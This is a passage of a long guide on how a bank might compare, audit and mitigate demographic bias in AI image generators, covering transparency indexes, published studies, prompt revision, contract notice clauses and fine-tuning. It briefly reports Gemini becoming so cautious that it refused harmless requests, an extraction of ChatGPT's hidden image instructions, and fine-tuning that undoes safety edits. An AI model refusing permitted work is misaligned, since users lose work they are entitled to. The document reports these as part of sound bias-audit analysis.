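*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The 13 companies in this latest edition averaged 41 points out of 100, down 17 points from a year earlier. Midjourney, best known for its image generator, tied with xAI for last place at 14. Midjourney, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

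Of these four companies, only Midjourney was scored on an image model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Midjourney V7, but it lists the reasoning model o3 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 for Google and Nova Premier for Amazon. The scores therefore don't show how openly those three companies document their image systems. Adobe isn't among the 13 companies scored. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers gathered the information on Midjourney themselves.

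A transparent vendor can also have a biased model. It could publish every prompt and count, and the counts could show that 5% of the managers in its model's images are women. The bank would still be better off, because it would know what it was buying. The bank mainly learns from the index that it will have to ask for information, and that it has more leverage before it signs than afterwards.

### Licensed training data and indemnities

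Adobe describes Firefly as designed for safe commercial use. In the marketing of image generators, phrases like this usually refer to licensed training data and an indemnity. Licensed training data means the vendor had permission to train on the pictures. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain legal costs, typically those of a claim that a generated picture infringes someone's copyright.

A bank may have good reason to insist on licensed training images and a copyright indemnity, but neither is evidence about bias. A fully licensed set of images can still show mostly male managers. Adobe found a related problem in its own stock library, where a search for "Indian women at work" returned generic, repetitive pictures that didn't represent India's workforce. A copyright indemnity also wouldn't normally cover a complaint that a careers page put women off applying. The bank should score legal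 protection and bias separately, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a missing result on the other.

### Independent comparisons

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* compared an OpenAI model with a Google model, using the versions available on 28 January 2026 with default settings. The study accessed Google's model through Google's cloud service and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. It used DeepFace to label the 1,600 pictures from each model.

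| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Closer to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% | Gemini |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% | GPT |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% | Gemini |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% | GPT |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% | GPT |

The two models had opposite defaults, and each was closer to an equal share on two of the four prompts. A buyer who tested only "a human being" would have chosen Google's Gemini, and one who tested only "a person" would have chosen OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. With all four prompts pooled, GPT Image 1.5 was 21 points from an equal share and Gemini was 44. But pooling understates GPT's gap, because its surplus of women for "someone" partly offsets its shortage on the other prompts. Averaging the gaps for each prompt raises GPT's to 32 points and leaves Gemini's at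 44.

DeepFace labelled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as White, which suggests little difference between the two. But when skin colour was measured, about 18% of Gemini's faces for "a person" fell in the darker half of the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, compared with 0.2% of GPT's. The study suggests that make-up may account for part of this difference. The people in Gemini's pictures averaged about 27 years old, and those in GPT's about 32. Which model looks better therefore depends on the attribute and on how the tester measures it.

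None of these prompts mentions a job, so the bank can't learn from the results how either model draws managers. Both models are also out of date, because Google has since released Nano Banana 2 and 2.1, and OpenAI has released Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. It found that general-purpose models became less biased over the period, while models adapted to art or anime styles became more biased. A vendor could cite the improvement in general-purpose models to reassure the bank, but the study didn't measure gender or race, so it doesn't show that either kind of bias declined.

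Each model made three pictures of each of 100 random objects. Software then recorded which objects appeared, and the researchers combined three measures into one score:

score = −[ln(B) + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

Here B is higher when the unrequested objects are spread over many kinds instead of a few. H is the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture, so a model that adds a tree when asked for an apple does worse on H. M is the share of pictures in which a classifier couldn't find the requested object. A lower score means less bias.

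General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and photorealistic ones −1.59, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for anime models. Scores varied widely within categories. An art model had the best score overall, while one anime model failed to produce the requested object in 79% of its pictures. If the bank wants its adverts in an illustrated house style, it should test the style-adapted model separately, whether it buys the model or adapts one itself.

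Progress among the general models was also uneven. Stable Diffusion's score improved from −1.64 for version 1.4 to −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for the large version of 3.5. But Stable Diffusion XL, released between the last two, scored −1.45, worse than any of them. Gupta and Brown found almost no change in the average gender gap per occupation across four generations of Stable Diffusion. Both findings can be true, because a model can get better at drawing apples without drawing more women as pilots.

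Even a comparison that measures people at work may not find one model that is best on every measure. Among the five open models that Sufian and colleagues ranked, Stable Diffusion 3.5 came first for racial diversity and in the combined ranking, while Stable Diffusion XL came first for gender balance. A bank whose main test is the share of women among managers might go by the gender ranking and pick Stable Diffusion XL. But that model still drew mostly men in high-status professions, although it did relatively well in jobs such as doctor and journalist. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked it for a manager, it produced 4.85% women.

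### Why a ranking may not carry over

The bank's prompts differ from the researchers', and a small change in a prompt's subject can reverse a result. In *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder found that the people were white and male by default. For some jobs, including those in human resources, ChatGPT instead tended to draw a happy Black woman with a laptop. Snyder guesses that this was an attempt to cover up bias in the underlying data. A bank that makes recruitment pages will ask for many pictures of human resources staff, and a test of bankers and engineers wouldn't show what the model draws for those prompts.

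Settings also affect what a model draws. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to provoke forbidden content, 22.0% of the pictures broke its policy before filtering in standard mode, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the drop to training that teaches the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. The figures don't measure demographic skew, but they show how large the effect of one setting can be. With Images 2.6, developers can also choose between versions called Flare and Sunburst, and a published result labeled only "OpenAI" may not apply to either.

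An image model can give different results through a chat app than through a developer interface, even under the same name. The app may rewrite a recruiter's prompt without showing the change, while a developer's direct request may be rewritten differently or not at all. Researchers usually test through a developer interface because it lets them make thousands of pictures automatically. If the bank's staff will use the app, the bank has to test the app, even though that is slower.

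Finally, the vendor may replace the model. Google released Nano Banana 2 on 26 February, four weeks after the date of the versions in the Gemini and GPT comparison. Whitwam (2026) reported in *Google reveals Nano Banana 2 AI image model, coming to Gemini today* that the new model replaced the earlier versions immediately. Raisinghani (2026) reported in *Nano Banana 2* that Google's two previous releases in the series came in August and November 2025. Google has therefore released a new model about every three months, so a study can be out of date before it is published.

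An update can also change a model more than its version number suggests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as a new approach, different from the earlier DALL·E 3 series and built into the company's general-purpose model. Recent comparisons still include DALL·E 3, but those results are weak evidence about OpenAI's current image products.

Published rankings are still useful for deciding what to test. If a model has drawn almost everyone as East Asian or almost every "person" as a woman, the bank should test its successor for the same fault rather than reject it outright or assume that the vendor has fixed the problem.

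### Running the same audit on every candidate

For a fair comparison, the bank should test all four candidates within a few days of one another, using the same prompts, the same number of requests per prompt and the same pass rule. It should mix the pictures together before labelling them, so that labellers don't know which system made each one. Each candidate should run with the settings staff will use, even if those differ between systems, because the bank is choosing between the services its staff would have.

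The bank also has to check the labeller's accuracy separately for each system. If the labeller mistakes men for women more often in one system's pictures than in another's, the two systems will get different scores even if they are equally skewed.

The more candidates the bank tests, the more likely it is that at least one will score well by chance. In the audit of 100 prompts with five pictures each, a system that draws 40% women on average has about a 2% chance of passing the strict rule. If all four candidates had that same average and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 8%. The highest of the four results would average about 43%, even though no system was better than the others. The bank should therefore test the winner again with new prompts before signing, and report the second result to its directors.

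If no candidate passes, the bank shouldn't buy the best of them. It can keep using photographs for managers' pictures, or look for a mitigation and repeat the audit with it in place. If several pass, a difference of a few points between them probably means little, and the bank can choose on price, picture quality or contract terms.

The audit record should let someone else repeat the test or work out why a later one gave a different result. It should include:

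- the full model name or ID, such as `gemini-3.1-flash-image`, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* gives for that model
- the date, the access route, and the office or server that sent the requests
- the quality setting, picture size, thinking mode, web search and any other option, including those left at their defaults
- every prompt, any revised prompt the vendor returned, and every refusal
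- the pictures themselves, the labels and the labeller's version
- a saved copy of the vendor's card, since Google DeepMind warns that its cards may change over time

A model ID is useful only if it always refers to the same version. Some IDs refer to a fixed version and others to whichever is newest, so the bank should ask which kind it has. Even with a fixed model, the vendor may use filters or prompt revision that it can change separately. The record can't prevent such changes, but the bank can compare later pictures with the ones it saved.

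### Notice of changes in the contract

The result of an audit stops applying when the vendor changes the system, so the contract should make sure that the bank hears about changes in time to test them. A clause might read:

> The vendor will give the bank 30 days' written notice before changing the image model, prompt revision, safety filters or default settings. During that time it will keep the old version running and let the bank test the new one. If the new version fails the bank's audit, the bank may end the contract without penalty. The vendor may make urgent safety changes at once, but must report them within two working days.

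The clause names the parts of the system because a vendor might not regard a new filter as a new version. The bank's checklist gives the owner ten working days to repeat the test after a model change, so 30 days' notice leaves time for a second batch of pictures if the first is inconclusive. Keeping the old version running matters as much as the notice, because otherwise recruiters would have to use the new version even if no one had tested it.

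The exception for urgent changes exists because no responsible vendor would wait a month to block a newly discovered way of making abusive pictures. But a vendor could use it for almost any filter change by calling the change urgent. The reporting duty limits this problem because the bank learns when it needs to run the audit again.

The bank should also ask for the right to keep its test pictures and share its results with regulators. It could require the vendor to share the results of any demographic tests it has run, along with the prompts and labelling method. A promise that the system is "free from bias" would be much less useful, because it sets no standard for judging whether the vendor had broken it.

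A large vendor may refuse to alter its standard terms for one bank. The bank could then look for a reseller or cloud service that offers fixed versions, or give more weight to the open model on its shortlist. If it accepts the standard terms, it should assume that the system can change at any time and budget for regular retesting. If a full audit costs £2,000 in staff time and the vendor releases four models a year, the bank would spend £8,000 a year to keep its audit current, and it should include that in the price when it compares the candidates.

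## Prompt rules and automatic prompt revision

Once the bank has chosen an image system, the cheapest mitigation is to change the text sent to the image model. Staff can follow rules about how to describe people, the bank can pass every request through its own template or system prompt, and the vendor can revise prompts on its servers. All three leave the image model unchanged, but they give the bank very different amounts of control.

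### Three places to change the words

| Practice | What happens when a recruiter wants a branch manager | Who can change it | What the bank can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rule | The recruiter types "a woman branch manager greeting a customer" | The bank, by training its staff | The prompts people typed |
| The bank's template or system prompt | The recruiter types "a branch manager greeting a customer" and software adds "woman" | The bank, for everyone at once | The template and a log of what it added |
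| The vendor's prompt revision | A language model expands either version into a paragraph about clothes, setting and light | The vendor, without notice unless the contract requires it | The revised text, if the vendor returns it |

The changes happen in the order shown, so a later one can undo an earlier one. For example, a recruiter can follow the staff rule by asking for a woman manager, and the vendor's revision can still add a junior-looking uniform and a tray of coffee to the prompt.

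A rule about how staff write prompts needs no software, but it works only when people remember it. It can affect the mix of men and women in the pictures even if it never mentions gender. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compared two ways of asking Midjourney for 67 occupations, with one picture per prompt. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the role. A rule telling recruiters to write "a person who runs a bank branch" instead of naming the job might reduce the skew a little. The test had only 134 pictures, though, and most of the people were still men when the prompt described the role.

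A template adds fixed words to the prompt, so the bank knows exactly what it sent. With a system prompt, a language model chooses the words. The bank can write the system prompt if it runs an open model or if the vendor gives customers access to the revision step. Some tools let the user choose what should vary. *T-DIG* (2026) describes one that accepts requests to vary attributes such as gender or ethnicity, and warns that people could also use it to produce stereotypes.

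The vendor's revision is the hardest to control. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that users typically can't turn it off, and that they can read the revised text through developer interfaces but not on the vendors' websites. That access can also disappear. The researchers had planned to test xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt. If the bank relies on reading revised prompts, its contract should guarantee access to them.

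### OpenAI's change in 2022 and Google's pause in 2024

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL·E 2, to produce a wider range of people. OpenAI's announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, says the change applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", but doesn't explain how it worked. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) reported that researchers had noticed the system seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling users.

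OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures users' impressions, and OpenAI gave no count of the people shown. OpenAI's stated aim was to reflect the world's population, but the bank would probably not choose that mix as its reference for jobs in Dublin.

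OpenAI's later instructions were more specific. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. Under these instructions, the language model had to state each person's gender and ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone from the instructions by the following month, so a company relying on it would have lost that mitigation.

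Revised prompts from DALL·E 3 still varied ancestry a year later. When Urman and colleagues submitted "a family" in January 2025, one revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. An image of that family would score high in a count of ancestries, although few families look like it.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app added variety to pictures of people even when the prompt had already made clear who should appear. Google switched the feature off three weeks after launching it. Its explanation, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), is that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

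A request for "someone walking a dog" leaves ethnicity open, so the system has to choose one, whereas "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it. Historical requests are harder to recognise because the prompt can imply who was present without naming any group. Every United States senator in 1800 was a white man, but software that only checks whether the prompt says "white" or "man" will treat the race and sex of "a United States senator in 1800" as unspecified and add variety.

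Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning was in Gemini's prompt revision, its image model or both. He also describes a separate fault, in which the system became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", among other steps, according to NPR (2024). These promises concern procedure. Neither Raghavan's statement nor Pichai's note includes the share of pictures that were wrong. The episode still has consequences for vendors because the US procurement order treats this kind of manipulation as a defect.

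Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such an instruction can reduce accuracy. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict groups of people who took part in historical events, using 756 test cases. Software checked which of seven racial groups were present in each picture, and the researchers compared the results with facts from Wikipedia. DALL·E 3 correctly included or left out a group 64.9% of the time. When the researchers added a request for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" to the prompt, this fell to 56.6%.

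The researchers then had a language model look up who was there and add the facts to the prompt. With the diversity instruction still in place, accuracy rose to 68.6%, slightly higher than with no instruction. The labelling software makes mistakes, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the same software scored all three versions. For historical scenes, the bank should therefore have someone find out who was there and put that in the prompt, rather than simply switch its rule off.

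### The same instruction in five models

The bank can't assume that a sentence asking for diversity will have the same effect in every image system. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested such a request on five models. They asked for pictures of people in five jobs, first with a plain prompt such as "A CEO in an office", then with added instructions to show one person in a realistic style, avoid stereotypes and "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". They planned to generate ten pictures per job from each model with each version of the prompt, about 500 in total, which people then labelled.

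The table's last column gives the average gap from an equal share of women and men, calculated from the researchers' figures for all five jobs: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete.

| Model | Women among chief executives, before → after | Women among software engineers, before → after | Average gap per job in percentage points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 22 → 30 |
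| Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 32 → 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 31 → 30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 50 → 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 50 → 48 |

Raza and colleagues conclude that Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo diversified strongly, DALL·E 3 responded little, and Grok-2 often overcorrected. But only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo moved clearly closer to equal shares of women and men. Grok-2 replaced men with women in its images of chief executives and software engineers, so its average gap from an equal split barely changed. Imagen 4's gender shares changed a lot but often overshot an equal split, and its chief executives went from all White to 89% Asian and 11% Black. DALL·E 3's share of women barely changed for nurses but rose to 100% for two other jobs.

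Ten pictures per job is a very small sample, and a few percentages, such as 43%, imply that fewer than ten were counted for some jobs. Even with ten, a balanced model would have an average gap of about 12 points from an even split by chance, so the differences of a point or two in the table mean nothing. But a switch from no women to ten out of ten is far too large to be chance.

The wording of the instruction may explain the overcorrection. It requires diversity "across the batch", but image models usually draw each picture without any record of the others, so they can't ensure that half the chief executives are women. The easiest way to follow the instruction in a single picture is to avoid the stereotype, and if the model does that every time, all ten pictures show a woman. Inserting a randomly chosen gender into each prompt, as AlDahoul and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

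### System prompts that adapt to the request

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested how the language model inside an image system affects skew. Its benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 1,024 prompts, with 256 at each of four levels of detail. The simplest prompts give only a job, such as "a botanist". The second level adds one attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third adds an activity. For the fourth, a language model expanded the job title into a long description.

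The researchers ran the prompts on eight open models, four of which use a language model to interpret the prompt. They scored the skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everyone in the same group), leaving out any attribute the prompt specified. The four that use a language model were more skewed on average at every level of prompt detail. They also followed prompts more closely, so a vendor that improves its product in this way could also make the skew worse.

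More detailed prompts generally produced more skewed images. In a check that used a second labeller on six of the models, the average skew score was 0.81 for job titles and 0.86 for expanded prompts. One cause is that specifying one attribute can reduce variety in others. "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although the prompt didn't mention race or hair colour. The bank could therefore fix the gender balance in its images of managers but make the managers look more alike in other ways.

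The expanded prompts may also explain part of the increase. The language model expanded "a credit analyst" into a description of a woman in her late twenties in a black suit, and "a cab driver" into a description of a man with a weathered face. If a prompt describes a woman, all ten of its pictures will probably show one, so the score will be high even if the language model chooses women and men equally often across jobs. Whatever caused the increase, the bank shouldn't audit with job titles alone if its vendor expands every request into a paragraph.

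The researchers also designed a mitigation called FairPro. First, the language model uses the user's prompt to identify stereotypes or cultural assumptions that the usual system prompt might lead to. It then writes a new system prompt for that one request, keeping anything the user specified. Finally, the image system interprets the user's prompt under the new instructions, without any change to the part that draws the picture.

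FairPro reduced the average skew score from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA 1.5. Deleting the system prompt reduced the scores only to 0.890 and 0.867. With FairPro, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. If the score is the usual straight-line distance over the study's three gender categories, that is roughly a change from 95% of one gender to 87%. This is real progress, but far from enough to pass the bank's audit. Age skew barely changed in either model.

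In the same research, a fixed fairness instruction produced worse scores than no instruction. On job-title prompts, it raised the score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. These results came from a single run, so the small increases may be noise, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. FairPro lowered the score to 0.804 for Qwen-Image and 0.746 for SANA 1.5. It made SANA 1.5's pictures match the prompt slightly less well, while Qwen-Image's matched as well as before. It added about 1.6 seconds per request.

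All these results come from open models, where researchers can replace the system prompt. The bank could probably do that only with the model on its shortlist that it would run itself. FairPro would also make approval harder, because it writes different instructions for each request and nobody can review them all in advance. The bank would have to keep every generated system prompt and check a sample.

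### Stereotypes that revision adds

To find out how often prompt revision adds national stereotypes, Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. They began with 280 short prompts in English, 20 on each of 14 topics such as housing, work, politics and crime. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language used there, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With 31 combinations of place and language, this gave 8,960 prompts.

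They sent the prompts to three commercial systems that return the revised prompts: DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. This let them check the revised prompts for stereotypes before any picture existed.

The first measure was how far the revised prompt for a place differed in meaning from the revised prompt for the same subject with no place given. The United States differed least in all three systems, with average distances of 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. The low distances for the United States suggest that when no country is mentioned, the systems write something close to an American scene. A large distance isn't necessarily a fault, since a Finnish living room may well look different.

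The researchers then checked whether revision kept adding the same few words for a place, whatever the prompt's topic. For each place, they identified the words that revision inserted much more often than it did for other places, and counted the prompts that received at least one of the top ten. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, between 77% and 96% of prompts did. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts on almost any topic.

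Automatic revision often added tourist clichés to prompts. It added snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag to "a lawyer in Finland." It put "an opposition politician in Australia" in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby, and had a person doing sports in Egypt run past the pyramids. Typical additions for the United Kingdom included double-decker buses, Union Jacks, telephone boxes, pubs and tea, so a London recruiter who asked for "a branch manager in the UK" could easily get a picture of a bank with such things in it.

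These results don't show that revision caused what appeared in the pictures, because the image model might have drawn the koala anyway. The researchers therefore ran a paired test. They gave both the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revised versions to two open image models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions.

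With the revised prompts, the share of FLUX.2-dev's pictures for the United Kingdom whose descriptions mentioned a Union Jack rose from about 12% to 40%. For SDXL Lightning, it rose from about 2% to 18%. Mentions of rain rose from 0% to 9% for FLUX.2-dev's British pictures, and mentions of desert from 0% to 14% for its Australian ones. For each model, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common and only one or two became less so. Since the same model generated both sets of pictures in each comparison, the revised text must have caused the difference.

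The image models produced some stereotypes even from the original prompts. They put bindis and dhotis in pictures of India, and prompt revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the revision step would therefore not have removed all the stereotypes.

The paired test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, though a smaller follow-up on Switzerland had results in the same direction. The researchers chose one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to write all the revised prompts. The pictures came from open models, so OpenAI's own image model might respond differently to the same text. The researchers checked 150 of the automatic descriptions against the pictures and found no invented stereotypes, but they call that check informal. They also decided themselves which words were stereotypical.

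WORLDVIEW covers two vendors and doesn't include Ireland. It measured national imagery but didn't count women or skin tones, so it doesn't establish that prompt revision makes images of managers more male. The researchers point out that the same design would work for gender. The bank could use it by sending a few hundred of its own prompts to the vendor, saving the revised versions, and giving both the original and revised prompts to the open model on its shortlist. Before generating those images, it could search the revised prompts for "he", "she", "silver-haired" or, for the Dublin office, "pub" and "shamrock".

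DALL·E 3 also refused 72% of political prompts about mainland China, compared with fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none. A bank is unlikely to need pictures of politicians, but a review of revised prompts will miss any refusal, because a refused prompt has no revised version.

### A sample rule for the bank

These results favour a rule that makes its choice outside the image system, applies only when the prompt leaves something open, and records what it added. For adverts and recruitment pages, the bank's rule might read:

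When a prompt describes an invented adult without stating a gender, the bank's template adds "woman" or "man" from a shuffled list with equal numbers of each. Each role has its own list. The template adds nothing if the person is real, whether or not the prompt names them, or is a character from an earlier picture in the same campaign. It also adds nothing if the scene is historical or shows a real group; the writer must find out who was there and describe them. Writers describe the job, the action and the setting, and add flags, landmarks or national dress only if the brief asks for them. The template saves the original prompt, the words it added and any revised prompt the vendor returns.

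The shuffled list avoids the problem with "diversity across the batch" because each request specifies one person. It also gives exactly equal numbers by the end of the list, whereas a coin toss for each picture could leave a small campaign unbalanced. Separate lists for managers and customers prevent the bank from reaching equal totals by making every manager a man and every customer a woman. With two independent lists, about a quarter of the pictures will still show a man serving a woman, which is acceptable.

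Stated attributes come first because Google was embarrassed by overriding them. The exception for real people has to cover descriptions as well as names, since "our chief executive" identifies someone. Software can't reliably recognize a historical scene from a phrase like "the bank's founders in 1890", so the request form should have a box for the writer to tick for such scenes. The exception for recurring characters addresses a complaint cited in Popular AI. A user drawing a storyboard in 2022 found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next.

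The rule covers only gender. The bank could add age or skin tone in the same way once it has chosen a reference mix for that attribute, but it should add one attribute at a time. The system is more likely to get something wrong when a prompt specifies a 55-year-old woman with dark skin, a grey suit and a friendly smile.

### A paired test of the rule

The bank shouldn't adopt the rule just because the template works as designed. Even when a log proves that the software added "woman" to half the prompts, women may not appear in half the pictures. For example, if the system draws a woman in 80% of requests for one and a man in 99% of requests for one, an even split of prompts would produce only about 40% women.

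To test the rule, the bank runs the same prompts with the rule off and on. It can reuse the audit's 100 prompts with five pictures each, for 500 pictures per version. Both versions should run on the same days with the same settings, and labellers shouldn't know which version produced each picture. If the vendor changes its model halfway through, the bank has to start again, because it could no longer separate the rule's effect from the new model's.

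The main result is the change in skew. For each prompt, the bank compares the share of women among the pictured managers with the rule off and on, then averages the changes across prompts. It also applies its usual pass rule to the pictures made with the rule on, since a large improvement can still leave the system outside the limits. The test should include at least one attribute that the rule doesn't address, such as skin tone or age, because otherwise the bank could miss another skew, such as the added women all being young and blonde.

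The test also has to check obedience, meaning whether the picture still shows what the recruiter asked for. Suppose a reviewer looks at one picture per prompt from each version and checks the action, the setting and the number of people:

| | Rule on: picture obeys | Rule on: picture doesn't obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule off: picture obeys** | 78 prompts | 15 prompts |
| **Rule off: picture doesn't obey** | 4 prompts | 3 prompts |

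Obedience fell from 93% to 82%. Only the 19 prompts where the two versions differ can show whether the rule is responsible. If the rule made no difference, those prompts should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The bank should look at those 15 pictures before deciding. If, say, most of them left out the customer, rewording the template might fix the problem. This comparison is McNemar's test, which Urman and colleagues also used to find the words that revision made more common.

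Revision can interfere with precise requests even when it has nothing to do with diversity. Popular AI describes a study, summarised by Microsoft Research in 2024, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures by writing prompts. Automatic revision removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on that task. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests for adverts, but it is a good reason to measure how closely images follow prompts separately from skew.

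To judge quality, reviewers can compare pairs of pictures and say which they would publish, or that they have no preference. The bank should report the answers separately for pictures of women and men. If adding "woman" makes the pictures worse, as Microsoft often found with similar words in early generators, recruiters will keep choosing pictures of men, and the rule will have little effect on what applicants see.

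Finally, the bank should test each exception with its own set of perhaps 20 prompts. Most of this testing doesn't require labelling pictures, because the template should leave these prompts unchanged, and software can check that by comparing the text before and after. The bank still has to read the vendor's revised prompts and look at some pictures, since the vendor may add variety later even if the template is correct. Popular AI cites an Adobe Firefly user who complained in September 2025 of unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. That complaint is a reason to test for the fault, though a single complaint doesn't show how common it is.

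### The objection that such rules misrepresent reality

Some people object that a rule like this makes pictures less truthful, which is also the argument for matching the bank's real workforce. The objection is stronger for historical pictures, because Wan and colleagues found that a careless instruction makes them less accurate. People also object to prompts being changed secretly. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that changing prompts without consent made it harder to get accurate results from carefully worded prompts.

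The usual reply is that pictures made without a rule don't represent reality either. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Google's and OpenAI's models had opposite gender defaults, so they can't both be accurate. In the historical tests, DALL·E 3 was wrong about a racial group's presence more than a third of the time before anyone asked for diversity. Switching the rule off therefore means using the model's defaults, which nobody at the bank has chosen or approved.

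That reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every rule. An instruction can be as inaccurate as the default it replaces, as Grok-2's all-female chief executives show. It matters more whether viewers will take the picture as a statement of fact. They will take a picture of the bank's founders that way, so it should depict the founders accurately. An invented manager in a mortgage advert is hardly a claim about how many managers are women. A recruitment page falls in between, so the bank should publish its real figures there.

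The complaint about secrecy is easier to answer, because the bank's template can show recruiters the words it is about to add and let them change those words if they give a reason. If recruiters often override the template, the bank will see that in the log and can find out whether they have good reasons or simply prefer the pictures they were used to.

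## Retraining or steering the image model

Prompt rules do not change the image model. A company with access to the model itself can also change the model's defaults, by training it further or by altering its internal calculations while it generates an image. The bank has full access only to a model it can download, such as the open model on its shortlist, and it must check that the licence allows commercial use and modification.

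Some vendors offer fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a customer's own pictures. The bank uploads brand photographs and gets a private version of the vendor's model. The bank chooses the photographs and perhaps the captions, but it normally can't change the training goal or access the model's internal calculations. Companies usually fine-tune to get a consistent brand look, and doing so can add bias.

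### How a brand archive can add skew

Suppose the open model passes the bank's audit with 49% women among managers. The marketing team then fine-tunes it on 300 photographs from old campaigns so that new pictures have the bank's warm lighting and glass-walled branches. In 102 of the 120 photographs that show a manager, the manager is a man. If the captions mention only the brand, the training doesn't separate the look the bank wants from the people in its adverts, so the new version may produce mostly male managers along with the warm lighting and glass walls.

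*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes a similar narrowing. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on face photographs with DreamBooth, a method that teaches a model from a small set of pictures, and the resulting images covered a narrow range of demographics and ages. Sorting the photographs into clusters and training a separate model on each gave more variety, although the researchers judged this by looking at examples.

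Fine-tuning on pictures unrelated to the bias might also undo an earlier correction. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited an old version of Stable Diffusion to balance gender in six professions, then fine-tuned it on pictures such as anime scenes. The edit had cut one gender's share of chief executives from 88% to 50%, and one kind of fine-tuning raised it back to 70%. With three of the four kinds, the share changed by an average of 11.5 percentage points per profession. The gender result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers made only 30 pictures per profession, and two batches of 30 from an unchanged, balanced model would differ by about 10 points on average.

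Their safety result is stronger. People judged 2 of 50 pictures unsafe after an edit to remove unsafe content, and 11 after a light form of fine-tuning, about as many as before the edit. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, also found that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

The bank's audit covered the model before fine-tuning, so the bank has to repeat it, even though the vendor changed nothing. The contract's notice clause won't prompt a new audit, because the bank made the change itself, so the checklist should count the bank's own fine-tuning as a model change. Vice and colleagues found that style-adapted models tend to be more biased, which is another reason to retest.

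The bank can reduce the risk by choosing its training photographs as carefully as its audit prompts. If it used equal numbers of men and women from the archive, it would have only 36 photographs of managers, so it may need to commission more. Captions that describe the person as well as the brand should also help, because the model can then associate words with each person's appearance.

### Fine-tuning towards a target mix

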